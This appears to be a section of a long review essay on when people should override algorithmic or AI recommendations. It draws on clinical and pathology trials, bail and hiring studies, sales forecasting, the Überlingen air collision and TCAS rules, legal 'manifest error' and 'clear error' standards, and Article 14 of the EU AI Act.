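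Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own. This suggests that the doctors either rejected some of GPT-4's right answers or never obtained them.

Two studies of pathologists' work counted how often wrong advice led them to abandon a right judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right judgment with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more frequent, though it appeared to make them larger.

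Harmful changes were much rarer in a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where pathologists made diagnoses both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 of those 120, a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the wrong prediction. The pathologists may have got some of the other 108 cases wrong even without the AI, so they did not necessarily catch its errors. Harmful changes were rare partly because the AI was right in almost 98% of readings, so pathologists seldom saw a wrong prediction.

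These studies use different denominators, so their headline rates can mislead. The 38 harmful changes are 7% of all assessments in the tumour-cell study, and the 12 in the lung study are 0.2%. Designing an override rule requires the share of wrong advice that people failed to override, which neither percentage measures. If a system is almost always right, its rate of harmful changes could be tiny even if clinicians accepted all its advice.

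### Obvious and subtle errors

An exception for clear mistakes only requires people to catch obvious errors. Suppose clinicians override 40% of wrong advice. That could mean they catch every report on the wrong wrist and miss every error about a hairline fracture, in which case the exception would work well. It could also mean they catch 40% of each, in which case many clear mistakes would get past them.

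The rates in the table do not distinguish between these possibilities. Mishra and colleagues controlled how many recommendations were wrong, but did not grade the errors by how easily a buyer could recognise them. Their results suggest that such differences matter, because accuracy varied considerably between listings but hardly at all between participants, though some of the variation between listings must reflect whether the advice was right. Chen and colleagues included the same mix of errors in each set of 20 tasks. GPT-4 rejected good praise in three cases and accepted poor praise in one. This controlled the direction of the errors, but not how obvious they were.

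The court study comes closer, because it reports results for each legal requirement and some requirements are easier to check than others. Verifying the chain of title, for example, requires tracing each sale of the debt from one company to the next. Only six filings had a chain-of-title defect, and students caught half of them with or without the assistant. On the simpler question of whether the creditor had asked for more than it originally claimed, students with the assistant caught 94% of 18 defects and students without it caught 61%. These defects were in the filings rather than in the AI's advice, so the results are only indirect evidence of which kinds of AI error a reviewer would catch.

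An experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Mishra and colleagues discuss, provides more direct evidence. Inconsistencies in a language model's explanations made people rely less on its answers only when those answers were wrong. An exception for clear mistakes depends on people responding this way, but a contradiction is still only a warning sign, because a right answer might come with a muddled explanation.

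Mishra and colleagues also cite research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large mistakes. People seem to have focused on the model's reasoning and paid less attention to the case itself, so a detailed explanation can distract from errors that would be obvious to someone looking at the case.

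*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied the kind of failure people saw. The study showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

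This experiment did not test whether people notice obvious errors, because before bidding, participants saw a summary of how often the tool had failed. Errors on easy tasks are also not always obvious. An AI tool might mislabel one box in a simple diagram, which is easy to overlook, and it might make an obvious error on a hard task, such as leaving half of a complex diagram blank.

A glaring failure could make people distrust the tool altogether and reject more of its right answers. Anthis and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind on the bids, though failures on easy diagrams slightly affected what participants said they expected from AI. People bid less after seeing more failures, which was reasonable because they had learned that the tool was less reliable.

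An experiment that graded errors by obviousness would still have to distinguish noticing an error from acting on it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and only two examine doubt. Suppose a clinician accepts a report that describes the wrong wrist. She may never have compared the report with the X-ray, or she may have noticed the discrepancy and dismissed it as a typing error. A written instruction to reject any report on the wrong wrist would help if she had noticed the discrepancy, but not if she hadn't looked.

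## What happens in practice when people may override

In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that uses facts such as a man's age and habits to predict whether he will go to the cinema. The formula gives a high probability that he will, but someone who knows him learns that he has just broken his leg. She should drop the prediction, however good the formula's record is.

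The broken leg is the statistical counterpart of a clear mistake. Someone who knows about it can reject the prediction without asking how much weight the formula should have given to the man's age. The formula lacked a fact, rather than miscalculating as the bookkeeper did when she reported a whole number of pounds. That fact is easy to verify and settles the question almost by itself. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is very large because people who go to the cinema have almost never broken a leg that day.

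Few facts justify overriding a formula as clearly as a broken leg does. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that people who are free to override a formula think they have found such facts too often, and so spoil more right predictions than they correct wrong ones. Suppose a formula is right 90% of the time, and that 1,000 cases include ten real broken legs. Someone who overrides only in those ten cases corrects ten errors. If she also overrides in 50 cases where the man merely seemed tired, and the formula is as accurate in those as elsewhere, she corrects five more errors but rejects 45 right predictions. She ends up with 30 more errors than if she had never overridden the formula.

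Researchers have tested this warning against decisions by bail judges, hiring managers, sales forecasters and child-welfare staff. The tools in these studies were much simpler than current AI systems, and none of the data is later than March 2020. The studies are mainly useful as evidence of how people use the freedom to override.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers know the right answers in an experiment, but at work the decision itself often determines whether anyone finds out if it was right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem in a study of bail decisions in a large American city. A bail judge decides whether a defendant is held in jail or released before trial. The law in this city directed judges to release most defendants while minimising pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being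 arrested for a new crime. An algorithm added up points for facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges could override it for any reason.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Does anyone learn whether the defendant would have misbehaved? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Yes |
| Release | Detain (override) | No |
| Detain | Release (override) | Yes |
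| Detain | Detain | No |

The judges overrode about 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Nobody can check case by case whether a judge was right to jail defendants the algorithm would have released, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date. When judges override detention recommendations, we can see how the defendants behave, but only those the judge chose to release. If she picked the safest of the defendants the algorithm would have detained, their good behaviour would not show that the algorithm was wrong about the others.

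Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, since a strict judge's defendants may have a low overall misconduct rate simply because she releases few of them. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. By this measure, a judge who was stricter than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would do exactly as well.

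Some of the defendants in that hypothetical group were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. They used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose, with invented figures, that among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who released 80% saw misconduct in 12% of those they released, and judges who released 90% saw it in 13%. Extending the line to a judge who released everyone gives 14%, the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below that score. A judge with the same overall release rate as the algorithm and a misconduct rate of 16% would have done two percentage points worse.

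The method depends on extending the line correctly, though less so at the lower risk scores, where generally at least one judge released everyone. If the researchers had not used the random assignment and had assumed only that between none and all of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, they could have concluded only that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was between 0% and 98%.

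Employers have a similar problem, since they don't see how the people they reject would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Some applicants lost out to lower-scoring ones one month but got a job there later, so the researchers could compare how long each group stayed.

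Sales forecasts are easier to assess, because a company eventually learns what it sold whichever forecast it used.

### How the overrides turned out

The bail study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rates. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though this figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points.

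The defendants the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, while the estimated rate for all defendants, including those in jail, was 14.7%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the judges tended to detain people who were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. When the researchers divided the judges into two groups by likely performance, the better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's and the worse group's was 3.5 points above. A judge's results in the first half of her cases helped predict her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise, so the differences were not just luck.

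The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society, so a willingness to accept more missed court dates in order to prevent violent crime does not explain some judges' poor results. Nor does a concern for fairness, because the better judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities among defendants who posed the same risk.

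The hiring managers did badly too. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager passed over an applicant for someone with a lower test score. Across 91,000 hires, the 445 managers made about 22% of the possible exceptions. If they had made exceptions only when they knew something important that the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Instead, workers stayed 6% to 7% less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. Early departures were costly because every firm paid for initial training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

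The comparison with passed-over applicants supports this result. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants managers hired ahead of them, though this difference could be due to chance. The evidence on red applicants is firmer. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer.

The study's main weakness is that its data did not include job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looked like an exception. Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for the local labour market and the mix of applicants, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. They also checked whether managers were giving up length of service to get faster workers, and found no sign of this in the firms that measured output per hour.

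*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies based in Britain. Software produced a forecast for each product, which staff could then adjust. Excluding those at a retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points.

The effects varied widely around that average. Large adjustments tended to make forecasts more accurate, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, and over a third of the upward ones raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been more than 20 points. A later paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) also found that larger adjustments helped more and that smaller ones often reduced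 accuracy.

### What an override rate leaves out

A hospital could easily count how often its clinicians override a diagnostic system, but it would also need data on outcomes to tell whether they are overriding in the right cases. The better and worse bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, while in the hiring study, managers who made more exceptions got worse results.

People may also follow a recommendation because disagreeing with it is risky. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges expect from their decisions. For example, a judge who releases a defendant may expect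 less blame for a later crime if the algorithm recommended release. She might then follow the recommendation without thinking it any more likely to be right.

Sometimes the person who overrides is estimating something different from what the tool is designed to estimate. The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but comparing them with actual sales was an unfair test. Fildes and Goodwin found that the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which is naturally more than the most likely level of sales. The forecasters were still wrong to call these figures forecasts, and they had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable.

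Assessments of clinicians could go wrong in the same way. A clinician who overrides "no fracture" on a modest suspicion, because a missed fracture is much worse than an unnecessary splint, will often splint an unbroken bone. An audit that counted each of those overrides as an error would penalise her for a sensible policy.

### What the better overriders knew

The difference between the better bail judges and the others probably came from information that the algorithm did not use. Angelova and colleagues built a model to predict each group's decisions from only the facts that the algorithm had. If the judges had followed these predictions, the two groups would have had almost the same misconduct rate, slightly above the algorithm's, so the better judges did not make better use of those facts. In reality, the better judges did better than their predicted decisions and the others did worse.

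Some of this information was in the written report that each judge received. The report described the charges in detail and might note that the defendant was homeless, showed signs of mental illness or posed a threat to a witness. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The better judges therefore probably did not owe their success to an ability to read people face to face.

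In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. They were also more likely to release defendants on condition that they accepted supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems. Supervision and treatment may themselves prevent misconduct, so part of the better judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set rather than from more accurate predictions.

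Experience did not distinguish the two groups, so a court could not have selected good overriders by seniority. Gender, race, political affiliation and having a law degree did not distinguish them either. Only a police background did, and judges who had one were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Information from outside the tool also helps to explain why large forecast adjustments did well. A planner might know about a coming promotion that the software had not taken into account. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make a large adjustment only when they have a strong reason, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. If so, the size of an adjustment is a sign of how good the planner's information is. It would be a less reliable sign if a company accepted only large adjustments, since a planner with a weak reason could ask for a bigger change.

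Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, worked with a faulty risk-scoring tool. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. From August 2016, workers also saw a score from 1 to 20, which used administrative records to estimate the risk to the children. For the highest-risk cases, the default was to investigate, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to do otherwise. The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced wrong scores, partly because database queries had returned zeros instead of the correct values.

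De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that most were the same as or close to the ones the workers had seen. Although nobody had told the workers which scores were wrong, they were less likely to follow those scores, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from them.

Besides the score, the workers had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. If a score was calculated as if the family had no history with the authorities, but its file showed a long one, a worker could notice the conflict without calculating the risk herself. That would be a surface check, though the study does not establish that workers caught the errors this way.

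De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided the problem of unseen outcomes by comparing the displayed score with a corrected one. They found that workers departed more often from miscalculated scores, but this does not show that the children were better off. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction. Workers also have legitimate reasons to depart from an accurate score, because they have to consider more than risk.

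People may catch errors more readily in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of criminal sentencing in Maryland, where human mistakes had produced wrong recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

Outside information may give people less of an advantage over current AI. The bail algorithm used a fixed list of facts and ignored the rest of the report, but a language model can also process the officer's notes. To improve on its recommendation, a judge would need to know something that nobody had written down or interpret the written material better than the model does.

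### False broken legs

The worse bail judges also used information that the algorithm lacked, but they seem to have given weight to the wrong facts. They were much less likely than the better judges to release someone who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although Angelova and colleagues report that neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult and people about whom the pretrial officer had noted aggravating factors, although both facts did predict misconduct. In the survey, they placed more importance on demographic characteristics such as race.

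They also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Sometimes a person on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime such as homicide. The judge who heard about the arrest at work had usually not released that person, and such crimes were rare, so the judge learned almost nothing from it about the next defendant. Yet over the next four shifts, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

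Across all the judges, the fall in release rates was concentrated among low-risk defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. It was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Misconduct did not detectably decline, and release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift. If the judges had learned something lasting about risk, their behaviour would probably not have changed back so quickly.

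The forecasters made a similar mistake with sales graphs. They looked closely at recent movements and found an explanation for each, even though many were random. A forecaster might say that customers had stocked up before a price rise, and that high interest rates had stopped them from doing so before the previous year's rise. These explanations made the forecasters too confident that their adjustments would help. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the many mistaken upward adjustments to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged. They also suspect that staff made some of the small adjustments only to show that they were doing their job.

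A missing telephone number, like a broken leg, is a definite and easily verified fact that the algorithm did not take into account. But it is almost as common among people who will turn up in court as among people who will not, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Like Quigley's accidental expert, the judge knows something that the authority does not, but she would need a record of many past cases, not a closer look at this one, to learn whether it matters.

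Few organisations keep such a record. In a survey of 149 forecasters, mostly in the United States, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments. But Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the companies they observed did so effectively, even though each eventually learned its actual sales.

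## Existing rules that permit departure only for clear error

The bail judges and hiring managers could override a recommendation for any reason. Other institutions require people to follow a decision except on narrow grounds. Airline pilots must obey an automatic collision warning, parties to a contract must accept an expert's valuation, appeal judges must accept a trial judge's findings of fact, and soldiers must obey orders. In each case, someone has had to define which reasons justify a refusal.

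### Collision warnings that pilots must obey

Large passenger aircraft carry a device called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which regulators also call ACAS. It sends signals to nearby aircraft, receives their altitudes in reply, and calculates whether any will come too close. At cruising altitude, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the predicted closest point. If the danger persists, about 35 seconds before that point the device issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise adjust vertical speed. When both aircraft carry the device, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

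The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* gives the current British rule. Pilots must follow an advisory immediately "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft", even if an air traffic controller tells them to do something else. They must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

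The pilot applies the exception herself, within seconds. She has to judge only whether obeying the advisory would endanger her own aircraft, not whether it is right about the other one. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, adds that stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS. Those warnings come from separate equipment, so a pilot who hears one can refuse an advisory to climb without working out where the other aircraft is heading.

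Even a pilot with a good reason not to climb is not allowed to descend, because the ban on opposite manoeuvres has no exception. The other crew may be descending on their own device's instructions.

### The Überlingen collision

In 2002 the international rules were less clear. On the night of 1 July, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two were flying at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague was resting, maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar, and a delayed flight on another screen took most of his attention. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

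The table follows the timeline in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the findings of Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the crew begins to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the crew begins to descend |
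| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports the descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the crew continues to descend | |

When the first "climb" sounded, a copilot who had no duties on that flight pointed it out. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

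The investigators thought it understandable that the captain believed he was right. He had high expectations of air traffic control, may have doubted that TCAS entitled him to disregard a controller, and may not have known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory. The controller's instruction might have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level. It failed because only the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS.

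TCAS could reverse its advisories if a crew did the opposite of what it had instructed. But its designers had set several conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust. One was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories.

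Fifty-six seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's commander saw the Boeing. The navigator later said it would pass beneath them. The BFU explains that pilots can barely judge another aircraft's height or distance at night and at high altitude, and these two were closing at about 710 knots. The crews could not have recognised how close they were until the last few seconds. Seeing the other aircraft can feel like learning about a broken leg, but the sighting gave the crew very little information about whether they would collide.

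### Clarifying the rule

Before the collision, ICAO's operating procedures stated that nothing in them prevented pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Yet ICAO (2002) noted that its 1997 training guidance had already told pilots to follow an advisory that contradicted a controller. The Tupolev's manual was inconsistent too. One passage prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, while another described keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision.

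In a letter of 30 August 2002, ICAO asked governments to act urgently to ensure that pilots followed advisories, even against a controller's instructions. About a month later, the German investigators recommended that ICAO require this in its formal rules. Under ICAO's clarified wording, pilots must follow an advisory over a controller's instructions unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

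ICAO's rule also does not let a pilot rely on having seen the other aircraft. A 2001 American circular had let crews disregard an advisory if a definite sighting assured them of safe separation. ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and that she may misjudge what she sees, particularly at night.

Quigley would let a person consider everything once something looks wrong, and Lange would let a user reconsider when two comparably reliable authorities disagree. The Tupolev's crew had two authorities that disagreed, but they had about half a minute to decide between them and did not know what the other crew had been hearing. A ranking fixed in advance suits that situation. A good reason to rank TCAS above the controller is that it issues an advisory only when the normal means of keeping aircraft apart seem to have failed, so the advisory is evidence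 that the controller has missed something.

### How well pilots comply

Pilots still often depart from advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories in the busy airspace of western and central Europe, using radar data that covered 12 months and more than nine million flight hours. In the worst categories, pilots responded correctly about a third of the time. Airline pilots generally did better than pilots of cargo, military and business aircraft.

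In *What's going on up there?*, a shorter article on the study, Drozdowski and Michalski report that pilots followed 38% of advisories and ignored or did the opposite of 58%. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after an advisory, but almost a third of responses were still incorrect.

These figures include pilots who moved in the right direction but too slowly. A descending aircraft cannot start climbing at once, so Michalski and Drozdowski added a second scoring method that allowed for the aircraft's initial motion and the pilot's reaction time. Opposite manoeuvres, which are harder to excuse, reached 22% for "climb" and "descend" advisories, according to FlightGlobal.

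Pilots themselves report fewer departures. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* summarises a survey in which the European air traffic organisation and an airline association questioned 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. It reports that pilots did not follow 15% of advisories, and that the share of opposite responses was 6%. The main reason for not following an advisory, in 45% of cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft. Many pilots therefore seem to rely on the kind of evidence that the clarified wording warns against.

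Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots departed from advisories, so their study cannot show how many had a valid safety reason. It gives some evidence that compliance helps, since aircraft ended up further apart vertically when pilots followed an advisory correctly, and closer together when they did not.

A clear rule has not produced reliable compliance on its own, and aviation organisations have turned to practice and automation. EUROCONTROL recommends regular simulator sessions in which pilots do not know that an advisory is coming. The Tupolev's pilots had attended a TCAS course but never practised in a simulator. ICAO reports a recommendation that Airbus operators make full use of a mode in which the autopilot and flight director help carry out the manoeuvre.

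### Manifest error in expert determinations

Parties to commercial contracts in England often agree to let an independent expert settle certain technical questions, such as the value of a business. Fenwick Elliott's *WH Holding Ltd v London Stadium LLP (Formerly E20 Stadium LLP)* explains that, by default, the expert's answer binds the parties even if it is mistaken, provided that the expert kept to the instructions and there was no fraud. Parties who want more protection can add an exception for "manifest error". Their contract therefore determines whether clear mistakes bind, a question Raz left open.

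If the parties do add the exception, either can ask a court to apply it. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal finds expert's determination was not manifestly in error* reports that the court restated the test in February 2026. After an investigation "limited in time and extent", the error must be so obvious "as to admit of no difference of opinion". It must also be obviously capable of affecting the result. A misspelt company name would usually fail that last condition, but a small error can meet it. How much a judge may examine depends partly on the contract.

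The case concerned a payment that WH Holding, the parent company of West Ham United football club, might owe to the operator of the London Stadium. The expert had treated a purchase of shares and an option to buy more as a single transaction. In 2025 a High Court judge found manifest errors in the determination and held that it did not bind the parties. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. As Gowling WLG describes the ruling, the expert had started from an interpretation that differed from the judge's but was arguable, and the rest of his answer followed from it.

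The disagreement points to a risk in the test. Someone who has worked through a problem to a firm answer may find the opposite answer obviously wrong, even though nobody could have seen this without doing the same work. A clinician who has studied an X-ray for ten minutes could make the same mistake about a faint line.

In an earlier case, the High Court explained why courts keep the exception narrow. According to the National Law Review's *English Court Clarifies Grounds for Challenge to Expert Determinations*, it reasoned that if any wrong answer counted as a manifest error, dissatisfied parties could use the courts as a second forum. Raz makes the same objection to an exception for all mistakes. The reported cases do not show how many obvious errors the exception has corrected, since parties may settle such errors without going to court.

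### Clear error on appeal

American federal courts use the word "clear" differently. Under Rule 52(a)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an appeals court may set aside a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are "clearly erroneous". The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948) that a finding is clearly erroneous if the reviewing judges, after considering all the evidence, have a "definite and firm conviction" that it is mistaken.

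Appeal judges do not normally hear witnesses or take new evidence, but they may read the entire trial record, so an error can be "clear" even if it takes weeks of reading to find. In Perry's terms, the rule sets a high threshold of confidence but does not require the mistake to be easy to discover. Such an error would not be a clear mistake in Raz's sense, because the judges go through the merits to find it.

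The Supreme Court applied the rule in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). A trial judge had found that a city rejected a woman for a job because of her sex. An appeal court reversed the finding, and the Supreme Court restored it. The Court held that if a trial judge's account of the evidence is plausible, appeal judges may not reverse it merely because they would have weighed the evidence differently. The trial judge had seen the witnesses, had more experience of finding facts, and had already done the work the appeal court would repeat.

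In both this case and the West Ham case, experienced judges substituted their own view, and a higher court had to correct them. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that even judges who know the test can slip into reconsidering the merits, so a narrow exception may need someone to supervise the people who apply it.

### Manifestly unlawful orders

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, deals with soldiers who commit crimes under orders. A soldier has a defence only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". The article treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so a soldier who receives one must in effect refuse it or risk conviction.

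An Israeli military court gave a well-known account of what makes an order manifestly unlawful. In 1956, border police with orders to shoot anyone who broke a curfew shot dead nearly fifty Arab civilians at the village of Kafr Qasim. Many of the victims were returning from work and did not know the curfew had begun. When it convicted several of the officers in 1958, the court wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a "black flag" flying above it. Unlawfulness that is partly hidden, or that only a lawyer would notice, is not enough.

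The soldier applies this test first, often with little time and only the facts in front of him, and a court may judge him years later. He may be punished for refusing a lawful order as well as for obeying a clearly unlawful one. At Kafr Qasim, some officers responsible for neighbouring villages did not carry out the same order. People in their position could evidently see that it was wrong, but others under the same order fired on villagers.

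The size of the harm matters more here than in Raz's theory. A soldier can see without calculation that shooting families on their way home is a crime, partly because the act is so terrible. But great harm does not always make an order manifestly unlawful because, as Quigley argues, an ordinary soldier often cannot judge whether a use of force is proportionate.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and policing. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, and to remain aware of automation bias.

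Article 14 has no equivalent of "manifest error" or "jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". It lets overseers override the system but doesn't specify how sure they should be first or what they may consider. A clinician who always followed the system and one who overrode it at every disagreement could both have everything Article 14 requires, even though, with the system that is right in 90% of cases, the second would be wrong twice as often.

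There is a case for leaving the threshold out of the Act, because the systems it covers differ too much in accuracy and in the harm their errors do for a single figure to suit them all. But somebody still has to set a threshold for each system. The only bias named in the Act is over-reliance on AI, and an employer who trains staff only to resist it could make them more sceptical of correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

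For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 14 prohibits acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

This check reverses the usual default, because the output has no effect until two people accept it. Suppose that each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and that their errors are independent. Both would confirm only 9% of false matches, but at least one would reject 19% of true ones. This trade-off makes sense if a false match could get an innocent person arrested. The benefit shrinks if both people tend to mistake the same resemblance for a match.

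Nobody can yet say how well Article 14 works as a binding duty, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety law.

### What a hospital could borrow

| Rule | Ground for departing | Who applies it first | What they may consider | Time available |
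|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS advisory | Obeying would endanger the aircraft | The pilot | Information in the cockpit, with other safety warnings taking priority | Seconds |
| Manifest error | Nobody could reasonably dispute the error | A judge, if a party objects | What a limited investigation reveals | Months |
| Clear error on appeal | A firm conviction that the finding is wrong | Appeal judges | The whole trial record | Months |
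| Manifestly unlawful order | An ordinary soldier would see that it is unlawful | The soldier | The order and the known circumstances | Often seconds |
| Article 14 | None specified | The overseer | No stated limit | Varies |

The TCAS exception adapts well to AI recommendations because it depends on separate warnings that take precedence over the device. A hospital could list the facts that take precedence over its diagnostic system, such as a mismatch between the patient's name and the name on the report, or a printed maximum dose. The clinician would not have to decide whether she reads X-rays better than the system does.

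A limit on her investigation would also be useful. The hospital might give her two minutes to compare the output with the patient's record and ordinary reference material. If the error was then beyond dispute, she could reject the output. If she was still unsure, she would refer the case to a colleague rather than study the image until she had convinced herself. Without such a limit, she could come to call an error "clear" whenever she felt sure of it after reconsidering the merits.

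She should also treat rejecting an output as a separate decision from acting on its opposite, as the rule for pilots does. If the report describes the wrong wrist, she could splint the injured one as a precaution until she has a correct report. That option is less useful when waiting is dangerous.

The full strictness of the TCAS rule does not carry over to a single X-ray. Pilots have to obey partly because another crew may be relying on them to do so, whereas no other patient's safety depends on the clinician accepting the AI's output. The case for strict obedience would be stronger for an AI system that assigned ambulances to emergencies, where one driver's decision to go elsewhere could leave a patient without help.

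Clear-error review requires time to study a full record and a trial judge who has explained the findings. A clinician with a patient waiting has no full record to study, and often no explanation from the system that she can test. The standard would suit a hospital committee that reviewed disputed cases afterwards, but by then a patient might already have been sent home with an untreated broken wrist.

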